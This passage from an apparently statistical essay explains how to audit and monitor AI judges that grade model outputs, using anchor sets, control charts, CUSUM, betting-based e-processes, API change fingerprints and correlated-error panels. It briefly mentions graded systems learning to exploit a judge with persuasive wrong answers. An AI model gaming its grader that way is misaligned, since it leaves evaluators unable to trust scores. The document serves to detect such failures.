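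Actual savings are usually smaller than the limit. With the leading models of 2024 as judges, savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, exceeded a factor of two only for Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting judges give a probability instead of a plain verdict helped a little. With GPT-4 as the judge, savings on MT-Bench stayed below a factor of two for every model. These models are old, but the proof of the limit doesn't depend on them, and newer judges also have newer models to evaluate.

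AI judgments add even less to human labels when those labels are preferences. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. If each side won about half the time and there were no ties, *ρ*² would be about 0.13, and 400 human votes combined with the model's judgments would give an estimate about as precise as 460 votes alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena data and found that, with the Rogan–Gladen correction, none gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier set, GPT-4.1-mini gave a more precise estimate than the labels alone.

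### When no better method exists

Auditing a reference requires something more trustworthy than the reference itself. For a research-level proof or a long legal analysis, there may be nobody who can grade the answer reliably in the time available, and a second AI model mostly adds another opinion of unknown quality. The evaluator can sometimes change the task so that the answer can be checked without relying on an opinion.

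In mathematics, a system can write its proof in a formal language, and a proof checker can verify that every step follows from the rules. This removes nearly all doubt about the reasoning. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question, because a correct proof of a slightly easier theorem would also pass the check. This is usually much less work than checking the proof.

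Auditors can check code, data analyses and plans for operating a computer program by running them. A run gives firm evidence about the inputs tried but none about the rest, which is how faulty programs passed the simple tests in Wen and colleagues' study. Auditors should write new tests instead of rerunning the old ones. AI can do some of this work. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews AI judges that build their verdicts through explicit checks. When such a judge runs a program, the recorded result is better evidence than the judge's opinion of the code, and a person can repeat the run.

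For forecasts and some medical or business advice, the evaluator can wait for the outcome. Outcomes are independent of every judge, but they arrive slowly and often for only some of the cases. If an AI system sends 30 of 100 patients for a scan, the scans will show which of those 30 were ill. To estimate how many illnesses the system missed among the other 70, the evaluator would also have to follow up a random sample of them. A single outcome is also weak evidence about whether a probability was right, since a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain should see a dry day three times in ten.

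If none of this is possible, the honest choice is to leave the item unscored. Chen and colleagues decided in advance to drop any type of edit on which their annotators agreed less than 75% of the time. Two types of edit that made sentences longer fell below that threshold, with agreement of 69% and 40%. Chen and colleagues reported both as not measurable and left them out of the results.

However, the total must still include the items that auditors couldn't score. Suppose that out of 100 answers, auditors pass 70, fail 22 and can't decide on 8. Dividing 70 by the 92 decided answers gives 76%, but this assumes that the model did as well on the undecided answers as on the others, and the undecided ones are probably the hardest. Without that assumption, the audit supports only a range, from 70% if all 8 answers are wrong to 78% if all are right, before adding the margin for sampling. Dorner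 and colleagues give the same warning about judges that abstain when unsure, since a judge may abstain more often on one model's answers than on another's.

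## Monitoring a reference over time

A single audit can't show drift, so an evaluator who relies on a reference for months has to keep measuring it. This takes more than one kind of measurement, because the judge, the graded systems and the facts can each change independently.

### Three streams of checks

The first stream uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs with human labels. The current judge regrades some of these outputs at regular intervals. The outputs and labels stay the same even when the product under test changes, so a lasting shift in the grades must come from the judge, which includes its model, prompt and settings and the program that reads its replies.

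For the same reason, anchors can't be used to detect when systems have become too capable for an unchanged judge to grade reliably, or have learned to exploit it. Suppose a judge agrees with the human labels on 180 of 200 anchors and with auditors on 90% of current outputs. A new system then writes more persuasive wrong answers, and agreement with auditors on current outputs falls to 82%. The judge still agrees with the human labels on 180 anchors, because it grades those old outputs as before. Omni-Judge misgraded many correct answers to olympiad problems, but it could have passed an anchor check every day because it is a fixed model.

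Detecting this requires a second stream of fresh weekly or monthly audits. Fresh audits can also reveal a changed judge, but they cost more per item and don't show whether the judge or the outputs changed unless they are compared with the anchors.

In the third stream, people periodically relabel some of the anchors without seeing the old labels. If an anchor's label still gives China as the most populous country, a judge that correctly answers India will seem to have got worse. Relabelling can also show that the human standard has changed, as it seems to have among Chatbot Arena's voters. Some labels will differ even if nothing has changed, because experts disagree. At the 22.5% disagreement rate among HealthBench's physicians, that would be about 11 of 50 labels. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often two people disagreed when they first labelled the set.

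| What changed | Judge regrades anchors | Fresh audits | People relabel anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's model, prompt or settings | Grades shift | Error usually shifts | No shift |
| Systems outgrow or exploit the judge | No shift | Error shifts | No shift |
| The facts or standards behind the labels | No shift | Error shifts if auditors use the new standard | Labels shift |
| The product's quality | No shift | Auditors' pass rate shifts | No shift |

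### Control charts

Weekly audit results vary even when nothing has changed. If a judge agrees with auditors on 90% of outputs in the long run, a sample of 50 will contain 45 agreements on average, but 42 or 48 would not be unusual. A control chart helps separate this ordinary variation from real change. Walter Shewhart invented it at Bell Labs in the 1920s, and factories use it to monitor production. The chart plots each week's result around a centre line at the normal level, with a limit on either side. A point outside the limits raises an alarm.

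The limits are usually three standard deviations from the centre. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* items, the guide *P Chart* puts the lower limit at

*p* − 3 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*].

With 90% agreement and 50 audited outputs a week, the alarm threshold is 0.90 − 3 × 0.0424 = 0.773, or 77.3%. The alarm sounds at 38 agreements or fewer, because 39 out of 50 is 78%. An unchanged judge will score that low by chance about once in 310 weeks, or once every six years.

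If agreement falls to 82%, an average week has 41 agreements, which is still within the limits. The chance of 38 or fewer is about 18% in any week, so the alarm takes 5.7 weeks on average, and the fall has a one in five chance of going unnoticed for more than eight weeks.

In 5.7 weeks auditors check about 280 outputs, and 82% agreement on a sample that large is more than four standard errors below 90%. The chart misses this gap because it tests each week separately.

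### Adding up small shortfalls with CUSUM

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from week to week. For the same judge, the evaluator can calculate

*S* = the larger of 0 and (last week's *S* + this week's disagreements − 7)

and raise an alarm when *S* reaches 6. At 90% agreement, auditors disagree with the judge on 5 of the 50 outputs in an average week, and at 82% they disagree on 9. The 7 is halfway between, following the usual advice, given in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, to set this allowance at half the shift one wants to detect. In a normal week the subtraction outweighs the disagreements, and *S* stays near zero.

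Suppose four weeks have 5, 8, 10 and 9 disagreements. *S* is 0, 1, 4 and then 6, and the alarm sounds in the fourth week. None of these weeks reaches the 12 disagreements that would trigger the ordinary chart.

| Agreement falls from 90% to | Average wait, control chart | Average wait, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 41 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 82% | 5.7 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| No fall (false alarm) | About 310 weeks | About 300 weeks |

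CUSUM is faster here with almost the same rate of false alarms, but neither method detects a three-point fall quickly. An evaluator who wants to catch a loss that small quickly has to audit more than 50 outputs a week. The ordinary chart is slightly faster for very large changes. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average waits of 2.0 observations for the chart and 2.6 for CUSUM when the level moves by three standard deviations, compared with 44 and 10 when it moves by one. It notes that people often run both methods.

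Both depend on an accurate baseline. If the judge's true agreement was 88% all along but the evaluator had measured 90%, the control chart would give a false alarm about every 74 weeks instead of every 310. A 2-point error is easy to make, because even a baseline from 400 audited outputs has a margin of error of about 3 points.

A chart of agreement also won't show a change in a judge's mix of wrong passes and wrong fails if the total number of errors stays the same. A second CUSUM, on wrong passes minus wrong fails, would detect the change.

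### Testing again and again

Many dashboards update with every graded item, and rerunning a statistical test at each update raises the chance of a false alarm. A standard test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Tests on a rolling window of recent items overlap, so the chance grows more slowly, but it keeps growing as long as monitoring continues.

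One solution treats monitoring as a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the judge has got worse. After each audited output, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + *λ*(*x* − 0.10)

where *x* is 1 if the auditor disagrees with the judge and 0 otherwise, 0.10 is the normal rate of disagreement, and *λ* is the size of the bet. With *λ* = 1, each disagreement multiplies the money by 1.9 and each agreement by 0.9. If the judge hasn't changed, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler can't expect a profit. If disagreement has risen to 18%, the money tends to grow by about 3% per output.

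The gambler's running total is an e-process. The mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 that in a game with no expected profit, a gambler who starts with 1 unit has at most an *α* chance of ever reaching 1/*α* units. An alarm set at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding falsely, however often the evaluator checks. The size of each bet can depend on earlier results but not on the result being bet on.

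If the betting starts just as agreement falls to 82%, the total typically reaches 20 after about 100 outputs, or two weeks. But if the gambler has already made the same bets for ten normal weeks, the total will have shrunk to less than a millionth of a unit and will take about 12 more weeks to reach 20. One remedy is to bet very little until evidence starts to build up.

Another approach is to start a new game at every point where a change might have occurred. *E-detectors* (2022) develops this approach, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes as the first with proven control of false alarms for many problems where the data's distribution is unknown. The monitor can add up the money in all the games or follow only the richest one, as in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026). Following the richest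 game is simple to calculate, because the monitor keeps a single total and resets it to 1 if it is below 1 before a new bet.

Restarting weakens the guarantee to one about the average time to a false alarm. If the evaluator updates the total once a week and sets the alarm at 300, that average is at least 300 weeks. But a false alarm may still be certain to happen eventually, as *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) points out. The same is true of the control chart and the CUSUM above.

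For the judge in this example, the restarting game is almost identical to the CUSUM. In effect, it subtracts 7.05 disagreements a week instead of 7 and raises the alarm at about 7.6 instead of 6, which delays detection by roughly a week. CUSUM is therefore hard to improve on for pass-or-fail verdicts. Betting is more useful for scores on a scale, where the evaluator may not know the distribution well enough to calibrate a CUSUM.

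### Telling a changed judge from a worse product

Yitao Li's *Who Drifted* (June 2026) combined anchors with betting to find out whether a fall in scores came from the product or the judge. Li took 1,498 items from each of two public datasets with human ratings. HelpSteer2 has chatbot answers rated on five qualities, such as correctness, and TL;DR has summaries rated on four. A cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, graded every item in a simulated stream of 1,200, and a strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded about 30% of them. Li ran one e-process for each combination of topic and quality to detect a fall in the product's scores.

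Separately, the strong judge regraded one of 200 anchors after every five items. With scores and labels on a scale from 0 to 1, Li calculated

*g* = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

for each regrading and compared it with *q*, the average of *g* over all the anchors when monitoring began. The money bet on a harsher judge is multiplied by

1 + *λ*(*q* − *g*)

and the money bet on a more lenient one by 1 + *λ*(*g* − *q*). Each quality has two such games, so HelpSteer2 has ten. The alarm sounds when any game reaches 2*R*/*α*, where *R* is the number of qualities and *α* the permitted chance of a false alarm. For HelpSteer2 with *α* = 0.1, the threshold is 2 × 5 / 0.1 = 100. Each game has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching it by luck, which limits the total chance to 10%.

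For example, suppose *q* is 0.5 and the judge becomes harsher by 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale, so that *g* falls to 0.425. With *λ* = 1, each regrading multiplies the money by 1.075, and the total passes 100 after 64 regradings. At one regrading per five items, that takes 320 items. (Real scores vary, and Li's method adjusts the bets as it goes, so actual times differ.)

The method gives one of three verdicts: no change, a changed product or a changed judge. If only the product alarm sounds, the verdict is a changed product, and if only the anchor alarm sounds, it is a changed judge. If both sound, the verdict depends on a guard window, measured in items. With a window of 50, the verdict is a changed judge if the anchor alarm sounds before the product alarm or no more than 50 items after it. If the anchor alarm sounds later than that, the verdict is a changed product. Close cases count as a changed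 judge because a product alarm from a changed judge is unreliable.

### What the experiments found

Li ran each test 60 times, introducing a change after item 300. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge. *Who Drifted* calls this a version bump, though it also meant switching to a smaller model. The new judge was slightly more lenient, raising most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07.

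| Anchors and regrading rate | Judge change detected, HelpSteer2 | Judge change detected, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 200 anchors, one per 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| 150 anchors, one per 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 50 anchors, one per 20 items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |

With the most anchors, the monitor took a median of 498 items to detect the change on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR. In a separate comparison, it detected the change in 97% of HelpSteer2 runs instead of 100%, probably because the alarm went off before the change in two of the 60 runs. With the fewest anchors, it detected the change in only 7% of runs.

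The method never attributed this change to the product, but the test was easy in that respect because the product monitor detects only falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them. The stricter version of Li's judge prompt was a harder test because it lowered most average scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR, enough to set off the product alarm. Half of the 120 runs on each dataset also included a real fall in product quality.

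With a guard window of 50 items, the method wrongly blamed the product alone in 29 of the 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and 5 on TL;DR. Widening the window to 300 reduced these counts to 10 and 0. The wider window didn't cause any more false verdicts against the judge, but it delayed verdicts against the product.

In the runs where both the judge and the product had changed, Li counted a verdict against the judge as correct, although it doesn't reveal the real fall in the product's quality. After such a verdict, the evaluator still has to check the product with a working reference. The monitor also missed some falls in quality when the judge was unchanged, detecting 41 of 60 on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR.

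Li then compared the anchor e-process with a rolling-window z-test, run at the 5% level after every regrading. On streams where nothing changed, the z-test gave a false alarm 75% of the time on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR, compared with 3% for the e-process on both. Page–Hinkley, a method related to CUSUM, kept false alarms to 8% and 3% after Li calibrated it on 60 unchanged streams. It detected every large artificial shift but caught the lenient judge in only 8% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 40% on TL;DR.

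The full arrangement cost about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge grade everything. The cheap judge contributed 0.125, the strong judge's grading of the product about 0.30, and the anchors 0.20. A version costing 0.21 on the same scale missed most falls in product quality. At Li's prices, regrading 240 anchors over 1,200 items costs about 37 cents. These figures exclude human labels, which both datasets already had but which would probably be the main expense for a team starting from nothing.

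### Why too few anchors lead to blaming the product

When a judge becomes harsher, the product's scores and the anchors' scores both fall. Both monitors then accumulate evidence, and the verdict depends on which one reaches its threshold first. The product monitor has an advantage if the strong judge grades six product items for every anchor it regrades, as it did in Li's smallest arrangement.

Li showed this by artificially lowering the judge's scores by 0.25 while leaving the product unchanged. With 200 anchors, one regraded per five items, the anchor alarm took a median of 120 items to sound on HelpSteer2, and the method never attributed the drop to the product. With 50 anchors, one regraded per 20 items, the anchor alarm took 420 items. The product alarm often sounded about 300 items earlier, far outside the guard window of 50. The method wrongly attributed the drop to the product in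 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR, so a team that trusted those verdicts would have withdrawn a product that was working properly.

The number of regradings seems to matter more than the number of items that go by. On HelpSteer2, 120 items at one regrading per five is 24 regradings, and 420 items at one per 20 is 21. The more lenient judge was a subtler change and took about 100 regradings to detect. At one regrading per 20 items, the 900 items after the change provided only 45 regradings, which explains why the monitor nearly always missed it.

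Changes in real judges vary even more in size. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 lowered essay marks by 133 points, about two thirds of a marking step on each of five criteria, while replacing Opus 4.5 with 4.6 lowered them by 19 points. An evaluator should therefore work out the smallest shift that would affect a decision before choosing how many anchors to regrade.

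### The limits of these results

Li introduced every change abruptly, at a known point in recorded data. A provider that gradually moves traffic to a new model would produce a slower drift, and a real stream may last far longer than 1,200 items. All the judges were Gemini models. Li also pooled the anchors across topics, so a change only in how a judge grades code would be harder to detect.

The method assumes that the human labels stay valid. If the standard behind them changes, the anchors can't show whether the judge or the standard has changed. *Who Drifted* recommends relabelling from time to time but doesn't specify how often. It also treats the strong judge as correct until the anchors show a change, so an evaluator still needs fresh audits to check whether an unchanged judge can grade new systems.

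A judge's scores may shift by a different amount on the anchors than on other items. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 as the judge of research proposals, the new judge was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 anchors and by 0.73 on a larger pool. With Gemma, the shift had been larger on the anchors than elsewhere. Anchors are therefore better for detecting that a judge has changed than for calculating a correction.

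An average can hide failures like Mistral-Small 3.2's, so Zhang and Yang check first whether more than half of the scores are identical, then whether the order of the answers has changed, and only then whether all the scores have moved up or down. Their check takes about 200 calls to the judge. They found it can work with as few as 24 anchors if these cover a range of quality, but they recommend a larger check when a result is close to a threshold.

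### Changes behind an unchanged model name

Unannounced changes to commercial models seem fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 commercial model services from 10 providers hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes across 29 services and 7 providers. The method compares the probabilities a model assigns to its next word or part of a word, and costs about 14 cents a year per service. Two of the providers the researchers contacted, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

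Many services don't reveal these probabilities, but an evaluator can still compare the text they return. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) send the same prompts to a model every few hours, 800 short requests in all, and use e-values to decide whether the pattern of answers has changed. In controlled tests, the method detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop from 0.7 to 0.6 in temperature, a setting that controls randomness.

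Leshin and colleagues found that, in real use, Kimi K2 was completely stable at its developer, Moonshot, in November 2025, but nearly every check of the same model at another provider, DeepInfra, detected a change. In December, their monitor flagged a third provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) makes such checks cheaper by finding prompts for which two outputs are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change to the model alters its answers. The reported cost is a thirtieth of that of comparable methods.

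None of these checks uses human labels, so they can run continuously. But they show only that a model's behaviour has changed, and moving the model to a new machine may set them off without noticeably affecting its grades. A fingerprint alarm is a good reason to regrade the anchors immediately, but not to adjust any scores.

### A practical schedule

The evaluator should save enough with each grade to reconstruct it later: the date, the versions of the judge and the graded system, the provider, the full prompt, the settings, the judge's complete reply and the score taken from it. Yang and colleagues also recommend logging what the grading program did when it couldn't read a reply. If the program records a failure as zero or retries with a different model without reporting it, a formatting change can shift the scores.

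Where possible, the evaluator should pin the judge by requesting a dated version instead of the newest one. If the judge is open-weight, the evaluator can keep it from changing at all by keeping a copy of the files. Zhang and Yang warn that a dated version from a commercial provider doesn't guarantee frozen weights. It also helps to avoid changing the judge and the product in the same week, because the two effects will be hard to separate.

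Anchors need to stay private. Someone who can see the labels can adjust the judge's prompt until it reproduces them, and good results on the anchors will then be weak evidence of how well it grades other outputs. Developers of the graded systems shouldn't have the anchors either, and the labels should never appear in a prompt. Regrading through a commercial service still sends the anchor texts to the provider, so the evaluator should check whether the provider may keep them or train on them. A reserve set that the judge grades only twice a year offers some protection. If the judge did equally well on both sets at the start but now does much better on the regular anchors, the regular set has probably leaked.

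For a judge in daily use, a reasonable starting point would be:

| Check | How often | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of a commercial judge | Every few hours | Automated |
| Anchor regrading | Daily, and before publishing a comparison | 25 anchors |
| Fresh audit | Weekly | 50 current outputs |
| Relabelling | Every three months | 50 anchors |
| Reserve anchors | Twice a year | The whole reserve set |

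If another judge's scores vary about as much as those in *Who Drifted*, 25 regradings a day would typically reveal a large change within a day or so and a subtle one in about four days. At ten minutes per output, the weekly audit takes one person a little over eight hours. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) offers a way to get more information from those labels. It combines a few trusted labels with many easily obtained predictions in a test that remains valid under continuous monitoring. A team that runs an evaluation only a few times a year can skip the daily checks and instead regrade all its anchors and audit a fresh sample each time.

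The evaluator can relabel old anchors without a separate project by mixing a few into each week's audit, so that the auditors don't know which outputs are old. Exam boards similarly mix in papers with known scores.

The alarm should go to a named person who can stop the scores from being published and whose work the scores don't measure. A product team has a reason to blame the judge when scores fall and to accept the scores without question when they rise, so alarms should cover changes in both directions. The same person should receive the product alarms and the anchor alarms, since neither is safe to interpret alone. The New York Fed heard about Barclays' false quotes in April 2008, but it didn't run LIBOR, and the fixings continued. Before anyone knows whose results an alarm will affect, the evaluator should decide who can suspend a score and how quickly that person must respond.

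## Comparing references with one another

When an audit is impossible or too expensive, an evaluator may still have several references of unknown quality, such as two judges and an answer key. Comparing them takes little effort and can show that at least one is wrong, but often not which one. It can't reveal a mistake they all share.

### The kilogram and its copies

From 1889 to 2019 the kilogram was the mass of a platinum-iridium cylinder in a vault near Paris. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures kept it with six official copies made of the same alloy. When the bureau compared them around 1990, the copies had gained an average of about 50 micrograms relative to the original over a century.

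The difference was only five parts in a hundred million, but nobody could tell what had caused it. The original might have lost material, the copies might have gained some, or all seven cylinders might have changed at different rates. By definition, the original had a mass of exactly one kilogram, whatever happened to it. Relying on the majority wouldn't have settled the matter, because the cylinders were made of the same metal and cleaned in similar ways, and comparing them couldn't reveal a change common to all seven.

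When AI models disagree, some of their verdicts must be wrong, but here too the disagreement doesn't show which. Lenz Research, which belongs to a fact-checking company, had five leading models rate 1,000 claims from its users on a five-point scale from true to false. All five gave usable verdicts on 997 claims. They did not all agree on 63% of these, and on 23% the two most distant verdicts were at least two steps apart. Similarly, it took two mathematicians to establish that Omni-Judge was usually at fault when it disagreed with GPT-5 mini.

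In May 2019 metrologists redefined the kilogram by fixing the value of the Planck constant, a quantity in physics that is the same everywhere. A laboratory can now measure a mass by balancing its weight against an electromagnetic force, so it can detect changes in the cylinder that used to define the kilogram. Laboratories still compare their results, and since 2021 they have used an agreed value because their best measurements didn't match closely enough. But the definition no longer depends on any one object. A few AI tasks have a fixed reference of this kind, such as proofs that a program can check, but most don't.

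### Twelve models against an answer key

Analysts checked LIBOR against default insurance prices because those prices came from a separate market. Evaluators can similarly check an answer key against the answers of many models. On 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a preprint that did this for MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key's.

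An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already found 34 of those 69 keys wrong. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, found 29 more wrong and could not resolve six. That made 63 wrong keys in total, and the models' shared answer was right for 61 of those questions. One of the other two questions had no fully correct option, and for the other the experts chose an option that neither the key nor the models had picked. Even if all six unresolved keys were right, 91% of the flagged keys were wrong.

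One question is about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The answer key lists both as falling. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports. A person can verify this in a minute once something draws their attention to the question.

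The method is cheap because people only have to look at the flagged questions. The 12 models gave about 65,000 short answers, which a program can collect and compare. To see how much work this saves, we need a rough idea of how many wrong keys there are. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys within the set, and the models unanimously opposed 34 of them, or 40%. If those 85 are typical, the 63 wrong keys are also about 40% of the total, which would be roughly 160, or 3% of the questions. Someone checking questions at random would have to read more than 2,000 to find 63 wrong keys. (*Are We Done with MMLU?*, the 2024 paper that introduced MMLU-Redux, put the share of faulty questions at 6.49%, but it also counted faults such as missing context.)

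In the same comparison, the method failed to flag 51 of the 85 known wrong keys, or 60%. It misses a wrong key if even one of the 12 models agrees with it, whether because the question is vague, because that model doesn't know the subject, or because it has memorised MMLU with the mistake included. If all 12 models make the same mistake as the key, the item looks sound. Requiring only ten of the 12 votes to flag a key would catch more wrong keys but also flag more right ones.

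People still have to decide each case, preferably without seeing the models' votes, and they can make mistakes too. Vendrow and colleagues compared their own corrections with MMLU-Redux on 100 high-school maths questions and found one question where an expert had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Yue and Vance's success rate depends on MMLU being easy for current models, which makes unanimous mistakes rare. On harder questions, unanimous disagreement with the key is much weaker evidence that the key is wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) had three models answer MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 of them (8.9%), every usable answer was the same and contradicted the key. Those questions are worth checking, but they can't all be assumed to be errors in the key. When two of the models were both marked wrong, they had picked the same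 option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after random shuffling.

*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each question in several medical tests. On three of the tests, 13% to 22% of the unanimous answers contradicted the answer key. On MedXpertQA, which is written for specialists, 79% did, and these made up about 23% of all questions on the test. Some of those keys may be wrong, but an evaluator who replaced them all with the models' answers would probably introduce many mistakes.

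### How many judges a panel is worth

Yue and Vance used agreement to choose questions for people to check. Evaluators also treat agreement as proof, reasoning that nine judges who all pass an answer are unlikely to all be wrong. That would be true if the judges' mistakes were independent.

The effect of shared mistakes is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose *n* judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times the variance for one judge. With *m* independent judges it would be 1/*m* times. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

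effective panel size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The panel's effective size equals its actual size when *r* = 0 and falls to one judge when *r* = 1. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.6 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.6), or about 1.6. Adding more judges with the same correlation hardly helps, because the effective size can never exceed 1/*r*. Ninety such judges would count as about 1.65.

*r* is the correlation between the judges' errors, not their verdicts. Two excellent judges agree nearly all the time because they are both right. Estimating *r* takes some trusted labels to identify the errors, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that the estimate settled after about 200 labelled items.

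Kohli had a panel of nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Voting by equally good judges with independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. On the 319 items where all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. On two similar sets of items, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although an evaluator needs labels to know which judge is best.

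*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) made the same calculation for newer models on RewardBench, the set of preferred and rejected answers. The July 2026 audit by Yang and colleagues measured the correlation among repeated votes from a single judge.

| Panel | Error correlation | Effective size |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
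| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading and five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Five votes from one MiniMax judge (Yang and colleagues) | 0.66 to 0.71 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Five votes from one Qwen3 judge (Yang and colleagues) | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.0 |

Asking one judge five times barely improves accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' audit, a jury of five votes from the smallest Qwen3 judge was right 48.2% of the time, against 46.3% for a single vote. Five independent votes would have done worse than one, at about 43%, because that judge was right less than half the time. Juries of different models did worse than they would have if their votes were independent.

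Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 between judges from different families and about 0.44 between judges from the same family. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Qwen judge and a Gemma judge gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims they both got wrong.

Better models also seem to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. The overlap was larger between accurate models, even if they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, weaker models scored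 too high because they shared some of its mistakes, and stronger models scored too low.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among leading models and tested its effect on grading. Nine judges marked the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled its own on a multiple-choice version of the questions, even after adjusting for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). A judge can therefore favour similar models even when it isn't being tested itself. One Qwen judge passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

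These two studies used older models, and results about AI judges tend to weaken over time. Of the ten findings on judges and raters that Queen and Zou retested, only three had kept or exceeded their original strength by September 2026. But Hossain and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 suggest that shared errors are still a problem.

Researchers count errors against a set of labels, so if a label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right appears to make the same mistake. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 5% of items, independently, and 3% of the labels are wrong. Each judge will appear to be wrong on 7.7% of items, and their errors will have a correlation of about 0.33 instead of 0. For judges that are wrong 30% of the time, the same bad labels add only about 0.02 to the correlation. Wrong labels should therefore have little effect on Kohli's figure for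 mediocre judges, but those in RewardBench could account for part of the 0.56 for three judges that are right 91% to 93% of the time. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels and found it small, but they used the less accurate open-weight panel, where a small effect is expected. Before calculating *r* for strong judges, it makes sense to recheck by hand the items that they all get wrong.

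Panels can still be useful. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven judges decided whether a model's final answer meant the same as a stored one. Their majority vote matched people's verdict on 96.0% of 400 conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. The eleven were unanimous on only 28% of the conversations, so many of their mistakes must have been individual ones, such as one judge being too lenient. Voting removes those mistakes, but it can't remove a misunderstanding that most of the panel shares. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified the difficulties that pupils showed in maths tutoring. The models agreed well with one another (kappa of 0.76 to 0.78) but less well with human experts (0.52 to 0.60), and taking a majority vote didn't bring them closer to the experts.

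Mixing strong and weak judges makes a panel more independent, but not always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues' panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. On RewardBench, its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only the three leading models. On a set of safety comparisons, the larger panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. People seem to be more independent of one another than models are. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent labels, while the nine AI judges were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges.

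Correlation also affects margins of error. Ten judges voting on 100 items don't provide 1,000 separate observations. In one category of RewardBench, treating each vote as separate produced a statistically significant lead in 28% of samples where counting each item once did not. In maths the share was at most 2%. Averaging the votes on each item before running the test avoids the problem.

### LIBOR's other warning signs

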